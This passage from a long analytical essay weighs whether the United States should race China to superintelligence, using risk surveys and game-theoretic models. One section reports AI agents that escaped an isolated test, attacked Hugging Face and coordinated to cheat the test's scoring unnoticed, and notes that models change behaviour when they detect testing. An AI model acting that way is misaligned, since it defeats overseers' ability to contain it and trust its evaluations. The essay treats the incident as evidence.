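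Another critic said niplav had assumed the conclusion by writing that success in alignment depends more on the problem's difficulty than on people's effort. Races matter for safety because they reward whoever puts less effort into it. niplav answered that the inputs did account for effort, since the consortium's risk was 2% and a hurried American project's was 10%.

Others questioned the chance of winning. The simulation drew the American and Chinese dates separately, so in many runs China got there years earlier. A reader suggested putting China one year behind, give or take a year. niplav tied the Chinese date to the American one and reported no perceptible change. This is surprising, because under the reader's assumption the United States would win about 84% of races, racing would be worth about 0.82, and the international project would need a nearly 40% chance of success to beat it.

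The most practical objection concerned the threshold for the international project. One advocate of such a project argued that a country need not stop racing to propose it, since it can keep going until the other side signs. Stopping first might even make a treaty less likely by letting the rival catch up. If that is right, the threshold nearly disappears. A country that returns to racing if talks fail gets 0.98 if the talks succeed and 0.754 if they don't, so any chance of success is an improvement, unless the race itself makes agreement less likely or the talks slow the country down.

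One critic thought that so many invented inputs made a numerical approach futile, and suggested ranking the possible futures instead. niplav correctly replied that a ranking cannot decide between racing and restraint, because each could lead to several of those futures with different probabilities. But this does not make the inputs any more reliable.

A second rough model, which its maker spent less than an hour on, shows that the result depends heavily on what racing is compared with. According to a critic's summary of the model, racing raises the chance that the United States finishes first from 70% to 75% but lowers the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. On these figures, racing increases the risk of loss of control by 25 percentage points and reduces the risk of Chinese domination by less than 9, so it is the better choice only if d is below about −1.9.

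The critic objected that the 70% chance of winning applies to a country that slows down a little, and that a country that stopped altogether would have a much smaller chance. If stopping left the United States with a 10% chance of being first, racing would remove about 39 points of domination risk and would be the better choice for anyone with a d below about 0.35. The same estimates of danger can therefore make racing much worse than slowing down slightly but still better than stopping unilaterally.

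## Evidence on how likely each catastrophe is

The break-even calculation depends on four probabilities and on the assumption that a rival who finishes first will dominate everyone else. Surveys and measurements exist for some of these inputs, but others are little more than informed guesses.

### What AI researchers believe about the risk

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published in full in a journal in 2025, 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions as in earlier rounds. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similar. The share who gave a substantial probability depended on the question's wording. Between 41.2% and 51.4% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, according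 to a passage IFLScience quotes from the study. When asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for people, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. Across 1,489 responses, the median answer to the extinction question was now 10% and the mean 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. It concludes that outsiders can't defer to the experts on this question because they disagree.

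The median rose in little more than a year, but that may be because different people answered, since only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the later survey replied. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, and so may those who find the worry silly. The survey's lead argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because earlier write-ups were too brief. But even a perfect sample would measure only opinion. Researchers do not learn to forecast extinction by building AI systems, and there are no past cases to check their forecasts against.

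The surveys also asked a different question from the one the calculation needs answered. Researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). They were not asked to assume that superintelligence arrives or that states race to build it. Suppose a researcher answers 10%, thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving, and believes all the danger comes from it. Her estimate of the risk if somebody builds it is then about 17%.

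One of Hanania's readers adds that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or curb AI. If so, their low estimates apply to a world where AI is restrained and should not reassure a government that plans to race. The survey answers may also overstate the risk of losing control, because the question covers permanent disempowerment by any route, and a researcher who fears a dictatorship equipped with AI might include that in her answer.

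The study that quotes the question also put it to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the 10% in its title is the models' estimate. Their answers add almost nothing to the surveys, because the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including many articles about the surveys.

People who work or have worked at AI companies have recently given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, though his statement as cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives no time limit. The same source reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years if there is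 no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure applies most directly to a race, because he assumes that nobody slows down.

These are the views of people who chose to speak. Irving's comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which recruited participants through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade admits this, according to Smartmania. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same article quotes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, telling Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon".

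Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of what they want done, but not of how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who thinks the risk is 3% could want a slowdown as much as someone who thinks it is 30%.

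### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI staff running the test did not know what was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

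The incident is good evidence for several claims that used to rest on theory. AI systems pursued a score by means their developers had not authorised. They cooperated on a large scale without anyone telling them to, and a leading company failed to contain them or notice in time. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Good results in later tests are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they look.

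It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test and showed no sign of a lasting plan to gain power. The test also called for hacking, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems. OpenAI could still shut them down. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, this was a loss of control that people could contain, well short of strict loss of control.

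Predicting from this evidence how more capable systems will behave requires a theory. A pessimist expects them to have the same habits, hide them better and be harder to stop, while an optimist expects them to understand better what people want from them. But understanding may not be enough. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), writes that building systems that know what people want is getting easier, but that making sure they care about it is harder.

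A rough calculation shows how much such an incident should change an estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk of losing control is 5% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard, which makes the overall risk 27.5%. If incidents like the one in July are twice as likely when alignment is hard, the chance that it is hard rises to two in three and the overall risk to 35%. Most of that figure still comes from the starting assumptions. Some specialists have changed their views more than this. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

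### How much of the risk comes from racing

No survey includes a question on how much racing adds to the risk, though the decision depends on that figure. Most of the case that racing is dangerous is reasoning about incentives. Brundage, for example, expects companies and countries to cut corners by default. The little evidence available comes from how companies have behaved in the commercial race.

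Some evidence suggests that competition wears down safety commitments. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. A footnote in *Against racing to AGI* records that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered that share. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches the prediction by critics of racing that a developer in a close race becomes unwilling to pause. The change is more telling because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its pace.

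That summer, however, both companies stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused again, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October.

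Actions normally count for more than changes to a policy document, and the pauses show that a company in a race can stop for weeks at real cost. But the pauses followed accidents that everyone could see, and the companies caught those accidents in time to recover. The old Anthropic pledge covered the harder case, in which a developer must stop because of a danger it only predicts. Both companies also paused in the same summer, so neither lost much ground to the other. Irving disagrees with the company chiefs. He told Reuters that they exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem, and that a company could stop on its own.

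A race between governments might be more or less dangerous than one between companies. A president who feared military defeat would be harder to persuade to pause than a chief executive who feared losing customers, but a government could impose one set of safety rules on all its companies and protect their work from theft. Nobody has seen such a race in AI, so how much it would change the risk is a matter of judgement. niplav's private guesses are about 60% risk with a race and 45% without, a difference of about 15 points or somewhat more. An estimate of no difference is also defensible, and people at opposite extremes reach it, some because they think alignment is easy enough for hurried developers to manage and others because they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that even careful developers will fail.

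### Who is ahead, and by how much

American AI is ahead of Chinese AI on every common measure, though these measures are hard to convert into a lead in months. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave the best American model 58 points in late September 2026. Xiaomi claimed about 46 for its own best model, which it said was ahead of other Chinese models with published weights. That 12-point gap may represent only a short time, because the best American score had been 53 earlier that month. Amodei's estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead is a judgement, made with access to unreleased American models but not unreleased Chinese ones.

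Computing power is easier to count. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took his estimate of a tenfold American advantage from a forecast by IFP. It projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell China the chip with the best performance for its price, the ratio would fall to about two.

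If a lead grows with the logarithm of this ratio, so that each tenfold advantage is worth Alexander's one to two years, a twofold advantage is worth only about four to seven months. Smuggling and export policy therefore greatly affect the chance of winning. Nvidia is now allowed to ship H200 chips to China, and these shipments reduce the US advantage that race advocates want to preserve. China hopes to make enough advanced chips of its own but expects this to take about ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

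By comparison, safety rules cost very little. The main American proposals of 2025 would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected its next big training run to cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the total to about 1% of the cost of the run, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these would reduce a 10 to 1 advantage to about 9.8 to 1.

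On the same logarithmic scale, that shortens the lead by three to six days. Even if Alexander's estimate were ten times too low, and ten such burdens each added 10% to training costs, the lead would shrink by five to ten months. That is a large loss, but less than unrestricted chip sales could cause. Some rules might even lengthen the lead. Californian law already makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that track the location of chips would make smuggling harder.

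Theft is the largest uncertainty. Brundage lists a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic had only recently claimed it could keep out sophisticated non-state attackers.

Estimating the chance of winning from a lead also requires a guess about how uncertain the finishing dates are. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of one year, an expected lead of six months gives the United States about a 69% chance of finishing first, a one-year lead about 84% and a two-year lead about 98%. Allowing for theft, 70% to 95% seems a fair range for that chance.

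### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

The Chinese Communist Party has not publicly committed to either pursuing or avoiding an AI that would let it dominate the world. Mateusz, who reviewed the evidence in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that AI was one of the Party's major priorities but not clearly its top one, and that the Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI. Chinese officials often talk about leading the world in AI, but that does not mean they want to use it to dominate other countries. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the American commission that called for a Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI cited no evidence that Beijing had such a plan.

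Alexander reads Chinese policy as a "fast follow" strategy. China accepts that its models will trail America's by a year or two, keeps the gap small by smuggling chips and copying advances, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner. He thinks this makes sense only if Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence. If they did, they would be alarmed at being two years behind, since a superintelligence could make robots and drones irrelevant. He considers Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, an exception to this disbelief.

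This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A government that believed in superintelligence but could not get enough chips might behave in much the same way, because following closely would be the best it could do. Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. But secret projects are hard to detect, and the Soviet bomb project surprised many Americans. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Much of the evidence that China is not racing predates the events of 2026, which gave every government more reason to take superintelligence seriously.

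The calculation depends on the chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States held back. A country that is not racing today could still build it later. If China had a 10% chance each year of deciding to build it and succeeding, the total chance would be 19% over two years and 88% over twenty. Two people who agree about Chinese intentions could therefore choose very different figures if one is considering a short pause for safety work and the other a permanent ban. The evidence can't narrow the range much further than 20% to 90%.

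There is even less evidence on whether China would be more likely than the United States to lose control of AI. No survey gives separate figures for American and Chinese developers, and China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first, according to Alexander. The assumption that Beijing would be much more reckless is a guess, so it is safer to begin with the same range for both countries.

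### Whether finishing first would bring domination

There is no direct evidence that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, since nobody has built it. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the participants in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on progress at about that speed. But his argument also depends on the new technology defeating nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that it probably would not.

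Before 1945, Fearon argues, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy its cities, so the larger and richer country usually won. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, yet no country dares to invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. An enormous lead in AI or wealth would therefore not by itself let one nuclear power conquer another.

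To escape this, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop every one the enemy launched. For the surprise attack, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. He draws on Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can always make it harder with decoys.

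The defender also has cheap responses. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. They could keep hackers out by disconnecting their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. They could also let commanders choose targets by coin toss, so that no computer could predict the choice.

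A perfect defence looks even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can fire many of them along with decoys. Even if missiles stopped working, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs. Fearon allows that AI might overcome these obstacles through highly effective mind control, but notes that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

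He concedes more than the popular version of his argument suggests. He accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that the rush to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also accepts that AI could help a country win conventional battles over territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and gives a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan as an example. He takes no position on AI systems that act for themselves, so his argument gives no reason to think loss of control is unlikely.

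Aschenbrenner answers that tiny drones or vast numbers of interceptors would do what today's forces can't. Fearon calls this sort of claim unanswerable. He argues that if AI may do anything physics allows, no policy could protect anyone, and it would make little sense to race for such power, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it does not show that the claim is false. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They mention the suggestion that people judging whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This does not answer Fearon's strongest points, which don't depend on imagining what AI would do. An untested operation with thousands of parts may fail however clever its planner is, and a leader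 who would lose several cities if it failed has good reason not to try.

Mateusz gives another reason to doubt domination, which is that being much more powerful than a country does not mean being able to control it. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the few people on North Sentinel Island, who live with Stone Age tools, have driven off every attempt at contact. These examples are less convincing than Fearon's. America lost its wars partly because it would not make the sacrifices needed to win, and no country has much to gain from North Sentinel. Mateusz is discussing what the United States could do within acceptable moral limits, and a ruthless conqueror would go beyond them. Permanent AI police would also remove the need for soldiers willing to stay, the problem that defeated most occupations.

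Fearon's argument protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. A Chinese superintelligence might dominate most of the world even if it could not conquer the United States. For an American government worried about its own territory, 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a Chinese victory leads to domination. Someone who cares about Taiwan, Kenya and Brazil as much as Ohio, or who thinks a superintelligence would find weaknesses that human planners can't see, could defend an estimate of 70%.

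### The range of each input

The table gives a range for each input and shows how much added risk of losing control racing could justify at the low and high ends of that range. Throughout, d is 0.5, and the inputs not being varied stay at their middle values: an 85% chance of winning, a 50% chance that China builds if America holds back, a 10% chance that China then loses control, and a 40% chance that a Chinese victory leads to domination. A Chinese victory without domination counts as a good outcome. With every input at its middle value, racing could justify about 6 percentage points of added risk.

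| Input | Range | Measured or judged | Added risk racing can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States wins a race | 70–95% | Computing power and test scores are measured or estimated; the lead in months and the risk of theft are judged | 4 to 8 points |
| Chance that China builds superintelligence if the United States holds back | 20–90% | Judged | 1 to 14 points |
| Chance that China then loses control | 5–50% | Judged | 7 down to 3 points |
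| Chance that a Chinese victory leads to domination | 10–70% | Judged | 2 to 11 points |

A government has to compare these figures with the risk that racing adds, which could defensibly be put anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points. The total risk of losing control in a race could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Both ranges are judgements, and the surveys measure only what researchers believe about the risk. Strategists can measure America's lead better than anything else in the table, but the answer depends much more on China's likely behaviour, for which they have only judgement to go on.

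## How the rival's response changes the answer

The break-even calculation assumes the rival has a fixed chance of building superintelligence. But a real rival is making the same calculation, and its decision depends partly on what it sees the other side doing. If the United States races, China has to fear an American victory, so standing aside becomes more dangerous. If the United States holds back, China has less to fear but may see a chance to overtake. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show which effect is stronger under given assumptions.

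The main dispute is whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, China does better by racing whatever the United States does, so American restraint gives it no reason to hold back. In a trust dilemma, China has good reason to hold back if it believes the United States is doing the same.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model of an AI race. Safety precautions slow a team down, so teams that are close together are tempted to take fewer of them. The danger grows when there are more teams or when teams know too much about each other's progress. In the model, a team never loses more from a catastrophe than it would gain from victory, which leaves out anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat.

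### A pause in each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, removes that limit. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but their equations are simple enough to check. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −C to both.

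A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of researchers, but none of those surveys asked about racing. One of them put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

Taking the risk makes a state faster. If its rival pauses, racing multiplies the state's odds of winning by e^(r/σ), where r is the 15% risk and σ measures how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires. With σ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.5, so a state that is level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing alone.

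Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing beside a rival that also pauses is the better choice when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

and pausing beside a rival that races is the better choice when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For equal rivals with W at 1, the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once loss of control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, loss of control has to be almost nine times as bad. The thresholds are so far apart because pausing alone cuts the total risk of losing control only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival will probably win. Pausing when the rival also pauses cuts it from 12% to zero.

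The thresholds correspond to domination values (d) of about 0.61 and 0.90. They hold for any size of prize, because W and C affect the choice only through d. The next table gives the value of each combination to one of two equal states, with loss of control set at 0 and a safe win at 1.

| Value of d | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
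| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

When d is 0.3, each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. When d is 0.8, each state does best by copying the other. They call this situation Trust. A state should then pause if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause too. When d is 0.7, it should pause only if that chance is at least 66%. When d is 0.95, both states pause without needing to trust each other, a situation called Safe Harmony.

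The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the United States would have a 90% chance of winning if both sides made the same choice. If it paused while China raced, it would still have a 67% chance, so once its d reaches about 0.49, pausing is its better choice whatever China does. China would raise its own chance from 10% to 33% by racing while the United States paused, and would do so unless its d was above about 0.79. If both governments' values of d lie between those figures, the United States pauses and China races.

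In the model, domination cannot be worse than loss of control, because W cannot exceed 1 and C cannot be negative, which keeps d from falling below 0. The model therefore cannot represent the view that Chinese rule would be worse than extinction. With these numbers, someone who held that view would race whatever China did.

The other inputs matter too. Recalculating the thresholds for equal rivals gives these results:

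| Case | d needed to pause beside a pausing rival | d needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 15% risk, σ = 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 5% risk, σ = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 30% risk, σ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

More uncertainty makes pausing easier because cutting corners is less certain to decide the race. A riskier race makes it easier to keep a joint pause but harder to pause alone. This odd result comes from assuming that a state's head start grows in proportion to the risk it takes. It would not hold if haste mostly caused accidents.

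A bigger problem is what "pause" means in the model. Roussel and colleagues present their results as an argument for a moratorium, but in their equations two pausing states still finish the race and one of them wins. With W at 1, the loser of a joint pause is beaten as thoroughly as the loser of a safe race. The model therefore describes two countries that build superintelligence slowly and carefully better than two countries that agree not to build it. If a moratorium meant that nobody won, and each state valued that as highly as its own victory, a state would not gain by racing against a pausing rival at any d up to 1. The case for joint restraint would then be stronger than Roussel and colleagues claim.

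They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would move the world towards Trust. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and President Biden's executive order. Trump has since revoked that order, so opinion in Washington has not moved in only one direction.

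### The suicide region

In most of these models, states become more careful when the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this does not happen in a race already under way.

Two states are again close to building AI, and the question is when one of them will deploy it. The first to deploy gains V if the AI does what its makers intend, which has probability π, and pays an investment cost, I. If the AI escapes control, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

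first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison, leaving πV − I. Suppose V is 8, I is 1, the loss D is 10 and the chance π that the AI is safe is 50%. Going first is worth −2 and going second −5, so a state would rather go first by a margin of 3. If D rises to 100, the values become −47 and −50, and the margin is still 3.

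A state therefore deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, which is 2 in this example, even though deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. The suicide region is the range between 2 and 12. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. When D is 100, for example, it runs from 2 to 102.

The algebra is right, but it compares only going first with going second. A third possibility, in which neither state deploys, is worth 0 to both. With V at 8, each state prefers that to going first (−2), and prefers going first to going second (−5). If both rush and each is equally likely to be first, the average is −3.5, which is still better than being left behind. That is a trust dilemma. Adding joint restraint to Tan's equations divides the possible values of AI as follows:

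| Situation | V when ruin costs 10 | V when ruin costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state wants to go first | Below 2 | Below 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 2 to 12 | 2 to 102 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 to 22 | 102 to 202 |
| Both gain on average from a race | Above 22 | Above 202 |

The suicide region and the trust dilemma cover exactly the same range. If V is 15, raising the harm of ruin from 10 to 100 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which makes joint restraint possible. A worse catastrophe gives a state no more reason to wait if it is sure its rival will deploy, but a much stronger reason if it trusts its rival.

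Tan deliberately leaves out joint restraint, arguing that the opponent will accelerate by default once a race has begun. But the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak. His equations fit the last weeks of a close race better than the years in which governments decide whether to start one. He accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution while the rival is far from finishing, but thinks it could reduce caution near the end, because a state that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unfinished system in self-defence.

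The two models also differ in how much one state's restraint lowers the total risk. In the example with equal rivals, pausing lowers it by 3 percentage points if the rival races and by 12 if the rival pauses. In Tan's basic version, pausing does not lower the risk, because someone always deploys and the chance of disaster is the same whoever does. C would also cancel in the other model if every winner, including one that had paused, carried a 15% risk.

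The catastrophe counts again as soon as one builder is safer than the other. If the first state's AI would be safe with probability π₁ and the rival's with probability π₂, going first is better by

π₁V − I + (π₁ − π₂)D

Tan uses this to explain why the people who fear AI most may race hardest. A government that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra motive to race, which he calls the saviour premium, and this premium grows with the size of the disaster. He points out that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified competing on such grounds, though they cannot all be right that their own project is the safest.

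The same formula can favour holding back, which he does not discuss. Suppose a hurried American project had a 50% chance of being safe and an unhurried Chinese one had a 60% chance. With V at 8 and I at 1, the United States should let China go first if the loss from ruin is greater than 30. A reader objected to niplav's simulation on the same grounds, that an unhurried rival might be safer than a hurried friend. Restraint can therefore have some value even when the rival goes on to build.

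Tan's equations understate the danger of defeat. He describes defeat as the loss of sovereignty, but in the equations a state that comes second to a safe AI gets 0, the same as if nobody built anything. A Lowy Institute article that puts the argument in plain language relies much more on "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". If defeat had a payoff of −4 in the example, a state would deploy at any positive V. The fear of domination would then extend the lower end of the trust dilemma to V = 0.

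He predicts that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters short of extinction, will not slow a race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. Events in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. After the Hugging Face attack, leading companies paused some work for a few weeks and their leaders endorsed a slowdown, but Trump rejected one. Short pauses by companies are weak evidence about what a frightened government would do.

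Tan derives two remedies from his equations. A penalty on the first to deploy would break the symmetry, but it would have to equal twice one state's loss from ruin, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much collateral. Sharing the prize is more practical. In the example, states would stop rushing excessively to deploy if the loser kept about 45% of the value, or almost 50% if the loss from ruin were 100. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both suggested offering rivals a share of the benefits, but a winner strong enough to dominate everyone could break that promise. The loser would have to receive its share, or some means of enforcing it, before the race ended.

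### The temptation to cheat

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two identical states that decide, before the race begins, whether to develop AGI safely or rush. According to Tan, cooperation becomes stable in their model once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The model also accounts for the profits states earn from AI along the way and how soon each expects AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

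In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie ask when two states would keep an agreement they already have. The agreement would rely on chips that can prove how their owners use them. In their model, if one state cheats and the other finds out, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. An uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe.

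Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheat's chance of winning, so the agreement holds as long as that chance is below 74%. Quick detection would keep the chance close to 50%. The 1.5 is a compromise, since victory might be worth 2 to 10 to a state that values every extra resource equally, but about 1 to a state that is content with what it has. If victory is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, so a head start that gave a cheat a 60% chance of winning would make cheating worthwhile.

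They admit that treating conquest and AI catastrophe as equally bad is unrealistic, and dropping that assumption can change the result a great deal. If being conquered is worth 0.5, the limit falls from 74% to about 61%. If it is worth more than about 0.72, a side gains by cheating even when the other side detects it at once and the race that follows is even.

A milder view of domination, such as thinking Chinese rule would be tolerable, therefore weakens this agreement, whereas it made pausing more attractive in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A state that cooperates under the hardware agreement runs no risk of domination, so a higher d only makes racing more attractive. In the other model, even a joint pause has a loser, and a state that pauses alone is very likely to lose, so a higher d mostly helps the state that holds back.

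The hardware model also has a flaw that its designers point out. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe is above one in three, a state would never cheat, however likely it was to win. In practice, a cheating state that was almost sure to win could use some of its lead to improve safety and lower the danger. The model therefore makes weak agreements look somewhat more stable than they are.

### Whether the rival will race anyway

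Many race advocates reject such models because they think the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". The American Enterprise Institute made the same case against the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement is good evidence that some people in China want to build superintelligence, but it does not show that Beijing would let them continue under an agreement or fund a crash programme if the United States stopped.

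Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, but they deny that any rival is. They argue that a country that races gives its rival a new reason to fear being dominated, and may also persuade it, wrongly, that joint restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can still use diplomacy or threats to stop its rival. They are more confident that racing changes a rival's beliefs than that it changes its interests. As evidence that no race had begun, they noted in July 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing many leading models openly.

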